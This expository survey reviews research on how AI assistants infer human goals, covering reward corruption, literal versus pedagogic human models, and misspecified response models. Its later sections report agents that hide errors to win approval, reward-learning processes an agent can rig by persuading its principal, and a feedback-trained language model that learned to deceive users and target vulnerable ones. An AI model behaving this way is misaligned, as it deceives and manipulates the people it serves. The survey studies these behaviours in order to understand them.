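In a simulation, the programmer supplies the reward, but a household assistant cannot directly observe how good breakfast was for the principal. It could ask her to rate the meal, but her rating would be another answer, and the mistaken person would give the fruit five stars. A sensor could instead record whether she smiles or finishes her plate. That signal does not depend on her answers, but someone has to assume that it tracks her goal. This assumption could fail, because a person who gives in to the smell of butter also finishes her pastry.

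Everitt and colleagues analyze reward signals that may be faulty. In each state s, a corruption function C turns the true reward, a number between 0 and 1, into the reward the agent observes. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. If any corruption is possible, one can replace every true reward r with 1 − r and keep the observations the same by adjusting C, just as the sign flip adjusts the planner.

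Limiting the number of faults is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some environments with ten risky states, an agent that knows at most two are faulty and reasons correctly by Bayes' rule can still lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. The agent settles on the state that looks best given its observations, and that state may be faulty. It can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so it has nothing to check the observation against.

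The situation improves if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. If at most q states produce faulty observations, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states, since a majority of the observations must be correct. A single observation is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe. Everitt and colleagues count assistance games among the methods with decoupled feedback, because what a person does in one state gives information about the states she could reach from it.

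The assistant could ask the principal whether she wants pastry for breakfast when she is in the bakery, the evening before, and an hour after eating. If at most one of these situations distorts her answer, two matching answers out of three show what she wants. This would work for someone whose judgment fails only when she can smell butter. But her answers cannot establish that this limit holds. Everitt and colleagues note that, without such a limit, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no faults from one in which every observation is wrong in a consistent way. They also say that their limit suits faulty sensors better than irrational people, since a sensor's fault depends on where the agent is, while a person may make the same error everywhere. Someone who is mistaken about wanting fruit will ask for it in all three situations, so her answers will agree even though they are wrong.

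## What happens when the machine misjudges whether it is being taught?

An assistant that is wrong about whether a person is teaching can misread her, even if she knows exactly what she wants. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to treat a teacher as though she were not teaching or to look for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching.

### Four pairings

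In their example, an assistant watches a person cross to learn whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is fine too, a literal human takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the grass is fine to walk on, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal assistant lowers the probability that the grass is fine to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A pragmatic assistant lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. The pragmatic assistant is therefore too certain if the person was not teaching, and the literal assistant is not certain enough if she was.

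Payoffs make the two mistakes comparable. Suppose the assistant can then take a shortcut across the grass, worth 3 if the grass is fine and −1 if it is not. A literal assistant takes the shortcut even after seeing her on the pavement, because 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is still positive. A pragmatic assistant takes it only if she did. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
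|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in the same order in every game where the two players share a payoff, whether that payoff is reward or the accuracy of the assistant's inference. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic human, A₀ and A₁ the literal and pragmatic assistant, and U the shared payoff. Then

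U(H₁, A₁) ≥ U(H₁, A₀) ≥ U(H₀, A₀) ≥ U(H₀, A₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- A₁ is the best response to H₁, so A₀ cannot do better with her.
- H₁ is an improving response to A₀, meaning that she does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
- A₀ is the best response to H₀, so A₁ cannot do better with her.

The human therefore doesn't have to teach well, as long as she does no worse with a literal assistant than if she had not tried to teach. The assistant, however, has to respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes.

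A literal assistant paired with a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant paired with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assistant is the safer choice. This is true of the worst case, but a designer chooses the assistant but not the person, and the theorem does not compare how much each mistake loses for the same person. In the table, reading a teacher literally loses 0.5, while reading a literal human as a teacher loses 0.25. The pragmatic assistant would therefore do better on average if more than a third of people taught.

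### People who were asked to teach

To study how often people teach and how closely they follow the model of a teacher, Milli and Dragan turned to an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people recruited online moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each tile color (orange, purple or cyan) could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colors were safe, and each played all eight versions.

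One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that group members would also receive the points this person earned. Two participants' data were incomplete, which left 29 people in each group.

People in the teaching group took detours through several safe colors and looped back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, yet won about as many points. A standard learning algorithm that assumes a literal demonstrator also recovered the rewards better from their paths than from the other group's. This fits the middle inequality in the ranking, since a literal learner gained from having a teacher.

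Milli and Dragan then gave the recorded paths to a literal and a pragmatic assistant, each of which had to pick the true reward function from the eight. The pragmatic assistant's model of a teacher came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In this model, a teacher values the points in the game plus a bonus each time a literal observer's belief in the true reward function rises. Milli and Dragan used the parameters that Ho and colleagues had chosen to make the simulated paths resemble people's.

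As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal assistant did with the teaching group. But the literal assistant also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one with the teaching group. The pragmatic assistant did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in some way that hurts the pragmatic assistant more than the literal one.

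Perhaps some people in the teaching group were not teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of that group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 percent taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

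They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two ways of acting from move to move. The best single setting for the whole group was an even mixture. When every simulated person followed it, the pragmatic assistant was right 97 percent of the time. When each simulated person instead used the proportion that best fitted an individual participant, accuracy fell to 90 percent again, so most of the loss in accuracy came from variation between people.

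Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic assistant still did better than the literal one in the simulations. It did not do better with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in ways that neither mixture captures. Another experiment in *Showing versus Doing* contains a possible example. People who had to show an observer which corner of a grid held the reward sometimes swerved on the way to it, about three times as often as people who were only collecting it. The researchers' model of teaching had not predicted this.

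### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of the teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The move-by-move mixture predicted people's paths far better than either pure model, even when it was 99 percent one and 1 percent the other. But the pragmatic assistant identified the true reward function no more often when Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture. They show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting a person's actions and still be worse for inferring her goals.

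The example has two goals, three actions and nine observations. Suppose that the principal wants tea or coffee each morning, and that the assistant sees whether she first reaches for the teapot, a mug or the coffee grinder. Two models give these probabilities for her actions:

| | Teapot | Mug | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mornings when she wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
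| Model 2, if she wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Mornings when she wanted coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, if she wants coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 is better at prediction. It gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times as high as model 2 does. To infer her goal, the assistant applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. The teapot and the grinder give the goal away under both models, so only the three mornings with the mug matter. Model 1 leaves the odds even on each of them, which gives the three true goals a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 favors coffee by two to one, which gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148. (The paper prints this product with an extra factor of 2/3, a slip that would reverse the comparison.)

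Model 1 loses even though it matches the observed frequencies exactly, because the assistant starts from even odds, although she wanted coffee on six mornings out of nine. Model 2's mistake about the mug happens to offset this error in the prior. If the assistant had started with a probability of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would have won by 0.148 to 0.128.

A wrong prior can't explain the result with real people, because each of the eight reward functions came up equally often. But a model can also predict better by capturing habits unrelated to the goal, such as how directly people tend to move, which don't help an assistant work out which colors are safe. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to infer goals rather than to predict actions, though they note that the calculation is harder.

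### How people and language models read a demonstrator

People seem to cope better with such misjudgments than the pragmatic assistant did. In a 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the same 464 recorded paths to new participants, who judged which colors were safe. The researchers told some participants that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colors, and varied this independently of whether the demonstrator had really been teaching.

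Watching someone who really was teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Believing that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by 1.14, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the belief was true. The effect of belief was only just statistically significant, and the instruction may have made people watch more closely. Still, wrongly believing that they were being taught did not appear to make people do worse, as it did the pragmatic assistant. The problem may therefore be that assistant's particular model rather than the expectation of being taught.

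*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes another option, in which an observer who is unsure whether a person is trying to show something infers this together with her goal. In the grass example, an assistant that thought the person equally likely to be literal or pedagogic would give the grass a probability of 1/5 after seeing her on the pavement. The literal assistant would give it 1/3, and the pragmatic assistant 0.

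Language models tend to interpret people pragmatically. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three of them instructions that left out a detail. With a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, and without having seen any examples, GPT filled the gap with the most contextually plausible detail 98 percent of the time, Claude 92.4 percent and Gemini 88.8 percent. With a second speaker, Literal Lisa, that choice was often wrong. After feedback suggesting such an error, GPT still chose the contextually plausible interpretation 79 percent of the time, Claude 92.4 percent and Gemini 70 percent.

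The models did report less certainty about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. With a speaker like Lisa, some people keep to the plausible interpretation but with less confidence, while others start to vary their guesses. These tests concern instructions rather than demonstrations, but they suggest that an assistant built on a language model may keep interpreting a person pragmatically even after evidence that she doesn't communicate that way.

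### Control instead of accuracy

In their paper on the block game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac briefly reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what a person does, however accurate its model of her, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They add that it is less overconfident than a literal assistant.

Their game supports the point about control. Whichever shape the assistant expects at first, the principal can get the shape she wants from a pragmatic assistant, but not always from a literal one. She only needs to know how the assistant will respond, even if its beliefs about her are wrong.

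A person who doesn't know this, or isn't thinking about it, fares differently. A literal human who wants the L still places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant takes that as a sure sign of the squat shape. With perfectly rational players, and a population in which 20 percent want the squat shape, as the assistant believes, the game's payoffs give these averages:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
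|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The ranking matches Milli and Dragan's theorem, and here the two mistakes produce the same loss, 0.4 each. That changes if the squat shape is rarer. Suppose 99 percent of people want the L, the assistant knows this, and everyone is literal. The literal assistant then builds the wrong shape for 1 percent of people, and the pragmatic assistant for 49.5 percent. The pragmatic assistant changes its mind readily, which lets a teacher correct it when it is confident but also lets an arbitrary choice overrule a belief that was right. It is also more overconfident than the literal assistant here, since it is certain of the squat shape when nearly everyone wants the L.

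The assistant would be more cautious if it allowed for a few people who don't teach. If it assumed that 5 percent of those who want the L begin at the side, a block there would raise its belief in the squat shape from 1 percent to only 17 percent. But the principal could then no longer correct the assistant with a single block.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their assistant with two goals and simulated players, so their results don't show whether people would learn how it interprets their actions and act accordingly. Testing this would require an experiment in which people without instructions work with both kinds of assistant and can see what each one builds. Milli and Dragan's data can't answer the question either, because their participants recorded their paths in advance and never saw an assistant respond. Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach, and suspect that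 simpler ones may be better for this. On either view, a person needs to be able to predict how the assistant will interpret her actions.

### When small errors stay small

Mistaking a literal human for a teacher is a large error about how she acts, but even a small error in the response model can lead the machine to infer a goal far from hers. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

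For the Boltzmann model, they find the exact condition under which an error in the model does little harm. The assistant's inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one only if the principal behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose goal is within ε of the principal's own. A wrong value of β meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards, as the two researchers had shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That paper classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, so its analysis could not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when β is wrong, the demonstrator's shortfall from the behavior the model predicts grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch matters very little.

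Other small errors also fail the condition. Suppose that the principal multiplies the value of a reward by 0.94 for each step of delay, and that the assistant uses 0.95. Any reward function can be changed by adding a reward of 94 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. To her, the two cancel, since 94 − 0.94 × 100 = 0, so she acts the same with or without them and her behavior can't rule them out. To the assistant, they come to 94 − 0.95 × 100 = −1, which is a reason to avoid the room. Multiplying both by a thousand changes that total to −1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two discount factors differ at all, the error can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds if the assistant is even slightly wrong about where she thinks her actions lead.

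Small errors about the choices themselves can also matter. With β = 1, someone who values pastry 0.01 more than fruit picks pastry 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This is harmless if she barely cares which she gets, but serious if she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, because her choices would then be just as close to even.

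Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a negative result. They show that when actions vary continuously, like the setting of an oven dial, an assistant can get a person's goal badly wrong even if its assumptions about her behavior are almost exactly right. In their example, the person is strongly drawn to a few ranges of settings that are too narrow to affect her overall behavior much, but that contain exactly the settings the assistant observed. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

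They then prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the response model, provided that the model and the person's real behavior are both strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that as the reward changes, the logarithm of an action's probability curves downward everywhere by at least c, so it can't rise, fall and rise again. A choice between pastry and fruit under the Boltzmann model meets this condition within any limited range of rewards. If the model predicts that she will pick pastry 88 percent of the time and she really picks it 85 percent of the time, the assistant infers a difference in reward of about 1.7 instead of 2.

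Log-concavity can fail in ordinary settings. In one example, a walk across a grid of nine squares, going up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up then leaves two separate ranges of possible rewards, and a slight change in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

The two papers seem to contradict each other about discounting because they differ in which reward functions the assistant considers possible. Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the response model, but they assume that the data identify the reward. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including those that differ only by credits and debits that cancel. Adding these leaves the probability of every action unchanged, so there is no downward curve in that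 direction. The largest possible c is then 0, and the bound 2/c gives no guarantee. Small errors in the response model can therefore stay small only if something else, such as a short list of possible goals, has already removed the ambiguity.

Hong and colleagues' experiments had such a restriction. In the one with human participants, ten people steered a simulated spacecraft down to a landing pad, and the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. People tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the assistant's model of the pilot step by step from near-perfect piloting toward that policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation policy.

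Hong and colleagues prove that a better model of people lowers the limit on the error in the inferred rewards. The error itself can still rise while staying below that limit, so the theorem is weaker than their conclusion that better models will steadily improve the inferred rewards. Their experiment also moved the model straight toward the policy that generated the data. Milli and Dragan's mixture was a more realistic improvement, since nobody knew the true policy, and it predicted people better without helping the assistant infer what they wanted.

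Hong and colleagues' measure of model error also helps explain why expecting a teacher is risky. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by its assumed probability, then averages it over the person's actual behavior. Suppose the grass is fine. If the assistant expects a literal human but the person is a teacher, the divergence is log(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69. If it expects a teacher but the person is literal, the divergence is infinite, because she takes the pavement half the time and the assistant had assigned that zero probability. Allowing a 1 percent chance that she is literal reduces the divergence to about 2.

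## Do answers to direct questions also need a model of the answerer?

An assistant that sees someone keep to the pavement can guess whether she minds if it walks on the grass, or it can ask her. In principle, the impossibility theorem covers her answer as well as her behavior. But she usually knows whether she minds and can say so in words they both understand, so it may seem that the assistant could do what she says without a response model. The theorem doesn't settle how much the assistant has to assume in practice to use an ordinary answer.

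### An answer is a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe answers and actions with one model. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options and apply the Boltzmann model to it. To interpret the choice, the assistant needs the option set C, the rationality parameter β, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into the robot behavior it stands for. The probability that she chooses option c is then

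P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is her reward function and the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. If an option stands for several behaviors, the model uses their average reward. The grounding function is necessary because a sentence or a push has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues work out the options and groundings for many kinds of feedback, including these:

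| What she does | Her options | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route she picks |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | What the robot has done so far, followed by standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | All the behaviors that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | A plus or a minus | For a plus, what the robot did; for a minus, what she had expected it to do |

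The last row is based on experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how its behavior compared with what they expected. A thumbs-down for a decent breakfast may therefore mean only that she expected a better one.

Instructions also need interpretation. Jeon and colleagues point out that if a person tells a robot not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving. But if she had wanted it to stay still, she would probably have said so.

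The same reasoning applies if the assistant knows that the principal wants either fruit or no breakfast at all, with equal probability, and she says "no pastry". Taken literally, this fits both goals, but she could also have said "nothing, thanks". Assume that getting what she wants is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and β = 2. "No pastry" could mean fruit or nothing, so it is worth 1/2 to her under either goal. "Nothing, thanks" is worth 1 if she wants nothing and 0 if she wants fruit. She therefore says "no pastry" with probability 0.27 if she wants nothing and 0.73 if she wants fruit, and the assistant's belief that she wants fruit rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Jeon and colleagues note that, for language, their model is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

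The 0.73 holds only if she considered saying "nothing, thanks". If she thinks it's rude to refuse breakfast, she will say "no pastry" under either goal, and the assistant should stay at 0.5.

### Options she never considered

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in a flashy wrapper because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. If a robot assumes she compared the two, it concludes that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts. This example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from.

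Watching her shop again makes the error worse. Suppose the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either pack by 2, with β = 1. After one purchase, it is 88 percent sure that she prefers the flashy pack, and after three it is 99.8 percent sure. Yet her purchases are no evidence of which pack she prefers, because the flashy pack was the only one in the set she was choosing from.

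Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she could think of, and a robot inferred how much she minded lava and delay. The robot did this once with her true option set and once with a wrong one. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned with the wrong set, averaged here over 24 cases of each kind:

| Was the best route among her options? | The robot's assumed set, compared with hers | Mean regret |
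|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of the errors did not change what the robot did. But in the bottom row, the highest regret was nearly 25. The worst cases occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, she could think of only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that she had rejected several shorter routes with even less lava, and inferred that she wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

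Regret can be negative because assuming the wrong choice set sometimes makes the robot more confident of something true. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and for any two sets A and B, it must be as likely that she has A and the robot assumes B as that she has B and the robot assumes A. Real mistakes are unlikely to be this symmetrical.

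They suggest that designers err toward large option sets, which make the case in the bottom row of the table less likely. This would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong by assuming too many options.

A question can help more, because if the assistant holds up both packs and asks which she would like, it knows what she is comparing. An open question, such as "What would you like for breakfast?", doesn't have this advantage, since someone who answers "fruit" may not know that there is pastry. But to list the options, the assistant has to know which ones matter. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot check its assumed set of options with the person, and fall back on some safe behavior if she chooses an option it had thought impossible.

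### What she believes happened

When the assistant asks a person about something it has done, her answer depends on what she thinks it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of it. Sometimes the hand only stopped in front of the ball, and people approved because it seemed on video to be holding the ball.

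*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its model, the person sees only a record of events, such as a log file. She values the record at the average reward of each course of events that might have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her comparisons between records then follow the Boltzmann model.

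In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can choose to hide error messages. If the installation fails visibly, the person rating it gives it a bad rating. If the log is blank, she may assume that the agent never tried, which she minds less. Training that treats her ratings as accurate therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which they call deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, is to sacrifice too much to make good work visible, for example by printing a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same record, any suboptimal policy that results from ordinary training on such feedback has at least one of these faults.

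One might expect the problem to disappear once the assistant knows exactly what she believes. It sometimes does. Lang and colleagues prove that her comparisons then determine the total reward of every course of events, up to an added constant and any changes that average to zero under her beliefs. (These changes must also be ones that a reward function over states could produce.) Suppose that a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and that she thinks the two equally likely. All of these rewards fit her answers:

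| Success, errors not hidden | Success, errors hidden | Average, which she judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 |
| −90 | 100 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the agent should always hide errors. No comparison between logs can rule out this row, because she can't see the difference it concerns.

In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation is silent, and the person answering can't tell it from one that the agent skipped. Her answers do determine the rewards here, because the only change that her beliefs leave open would make the total reward differ from the sum of the rewards for each step, which the model doesn't allow. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of her beliefs do little harm. Lang and colleagues also ran four simulated tests. Training that took her beliefs into account found the best policy in three, and ordinary training found it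 in none.

This model requires people to hold probabilities over entire histories of a computer, which they do not. Lang and Forré assume instead that a person judges an event by a few features, each of which she believes is present to some degree. Suppose the principal rates breakfasts by taste and health. She believes that pastry scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, and that granola scores 1 for both. She gives pastry a 3 and granola a 5, so taste has a weight of 3 and health a weight of 2. But the granola is actually no healthier than the pastry. An assistant that knows this, and knows what she believes about each food, can work out that the granola is worth 3 to her, although she rates it 5.

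The calculation works because she believes the two foods differ in health but not in taste. If she thought every food was exactly as healthy as it was tasty, the AI could learn only the sum of the two weights from her ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes she has seen.

### What she attends to

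A person who knows the options and the facts may still not weigh everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from a person's demonstrations, which neglect some features of the task, such as how close the robot comes to other people. The robot works out which features were neglected, then asks the person to compare routes that differ in those features. It also tells her which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them.

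Their response model gives each feature its own rationality parameter for each question. The probability that she prefers route A to route B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))))

where φₗ measures feature l, wₗ is how much she cares about it and βₗ is how much attention she gives it. The robot does not estimate βₗ from her answers. Without an explanation, it assumes that she attends equally to every feature. With one, it assumes that she attends only to the features it named, and it sets βₗ to zero for the rest.

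In a study with 12 people, explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the reward function. Starting from a prior that discarded what the demonstrations had suggested about the neglected features also significantly improved recovery, and the two worked best together. The researchers told participants what to aim for, so the study tested whether the robot could recover an assigned goal. Some participants seem not to have directed their attention as the model assumed, or to have done so reluctantly. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features herself.

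If a robot is wrong about how a person answers its questions, it can infer the opposite of what she wants. Suppose it asks her to choose between two routes by considering only its distance from her. Route A keeps the robot 2 steps farther from her than route B does, while route B keeps it 6 steps farther from her laptop. She values each extra step from herself at 1 and each extra step from the laptop at 0.5. If she considers only her own distance, as asked, she will tend to pick A. If she weighs both, B is better by 3 to 2. If she then picks B, a robot that assumes she ignored the laptop will take her choice as evidence that she likes having the robot close to her.

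The robot could avoid the problem by asking about two routes that differed only in their distance from her, but if it assumes she ignores the other features, it has no reason to keep them equal. Explanations caused a different problem in simulations where people attended exactly as the robot assumed. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the robot did well at first and then got worse with further questions, because it learned about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, though they have not yet tested when to do so.

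### Circular answers and the order of questions

A person who attends to different features in different questions can give answers that no reward function fits. Suppose the principal picks pastry over fruit, fruit over porridge and porridge over pastry, each 88 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each preference implies a reward difference of 2. The differences add up to 6 around the cycle, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. The best Boltzmann fit gives all three foods the same reward, so an assistant that trusts the model will conclude that the principal doesn't care which she eats.

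She may care a great deal, and choose by taste in the first comparison, freshness in the second and health in the third. A designer could make the reward function fit her answers again by letting the reward for porridge depend on which food the assistant offers as the alternative. But a reward function with that much freedom can fit any set of answers, and the answers would still not determine what to serve when all three foods are available.

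Circular answers show that something is wrong with the model. The wording or order of a question can also change an answer, but the assistant can detect this only by asking in more than one way. Suppose she picks pastry 88 percent of the time when the assistant mentions pastry first, and 50 percent of the time when it mentions fruit first. These frequencies correspond to differences of 2 and 0. If being mentioned first helps both foods equally, she prefers pastry by 1 and the order adds or subtracts 1. If it helps only pastry, because hearing about pastry is tempting, she has no preference and the order adds 2. The assistant has to decide which explanation is more plausible.

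An assistant might ask her which answer she stands by. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions also affects how people assess their own values. They describe another experiment in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. An assistant that argued with her this way would have to decide whether it had helped her see what she wanted or had talked her into something else.

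### Asking in order to get a particular answer

Armstrong and Mindermann try to capture that difference by defining overriding in terms of regret. But under their definition, leaving her alone can also count as overriding. Suppose she gets 8 out of 10 without help because she sometimes gives in to the smell of butter, and an assistant that took over her decisions could get her 10. Leaving her alone then has a regret of 2, while taking control has none.

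The assistant in this example knows her goal exactly and still gains by controlling her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an argument that robots should not blindly obey irrational people. They acknowledge that their definition does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) instead examines the rule an agent uses to learn its goal. It calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect, on average, to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent only gathers evidence about a reward function that facts outside its control have already determined.

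Suppose an assistant thinks the principal is equally likely to want pastry or fruit, and her answers are right 88 percent of the time. If she says pastry, its belief in pastry rises to 0.88, and if she says fruit, it falls to 0.12. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so its expected belief after asking is still 0.5, and it can't plan to push that belief toward pastry by asking.

A simpler alternative to Bayes' rule is to adopt whichever goal she stated last. She asks for pastry half the time if left alone, and 90 percent of the time after the assistant has spent ten minutes praising pastry. The assistant gets a reward of 10 for satisfying a wish for pastry and 1 for satisfying a wish for fruit, which is hard to find. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 if it leaves her alone and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if it praises pastry first. This simpler rule is riggable, and it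 rewards the assistant for persuading her.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might adopt. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child will adopt whichever career a parent names. The reward for success is 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. The child knows the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

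They also trained agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Every step cost 0.1, and an agent that asked nobody gave each goal a weight of one half. The researchers compared this agent with one whose goal was, by definition, whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both by the mother's answer:

| What the parents would say | What the first agent did | Its true reward | True reward of the second agent |
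|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knew what both parents would say. It avoided asking because the answer would have committed it to the less rewarding goal.

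The second agent's learning process is uninfluenceable because nothing it does changes what the mother would have said. A designer could similarly tell a household assistant to serve the wishes its principal would have expressed if the assistant had never spoken to her. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way. But the designer has to choose the imagined situation, and nothing in the grid shows that the mother is a better authority than the father. The designer also has to specify the process carefully in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

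### Training for approval

A Bayesian assistant with a fixed response model has no reason to seek flattering answers for their own sake, but a system trained on the answers does, because its training rewards approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by taking a small language model that had already had safety training and training it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

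The model learned to seek approval in harmful ways. When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it began to encourage them. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, which is the kind of deceptive inflation Lang and colleagues describe. In another experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and mostly behaved well with everyone else.

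In these experiments, some users gave a thumbs-up to good advice, while others gave one when the model told them what they wanted to hear. The training treated every thumbs-up alike, which amounts to using a response model in which approval always indicates a good outcome.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behavior only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of them hinted at who was easily influenced, so they were probably easier to target than real people would be. The researchers argue only that some real users plausibly give feedback like this.

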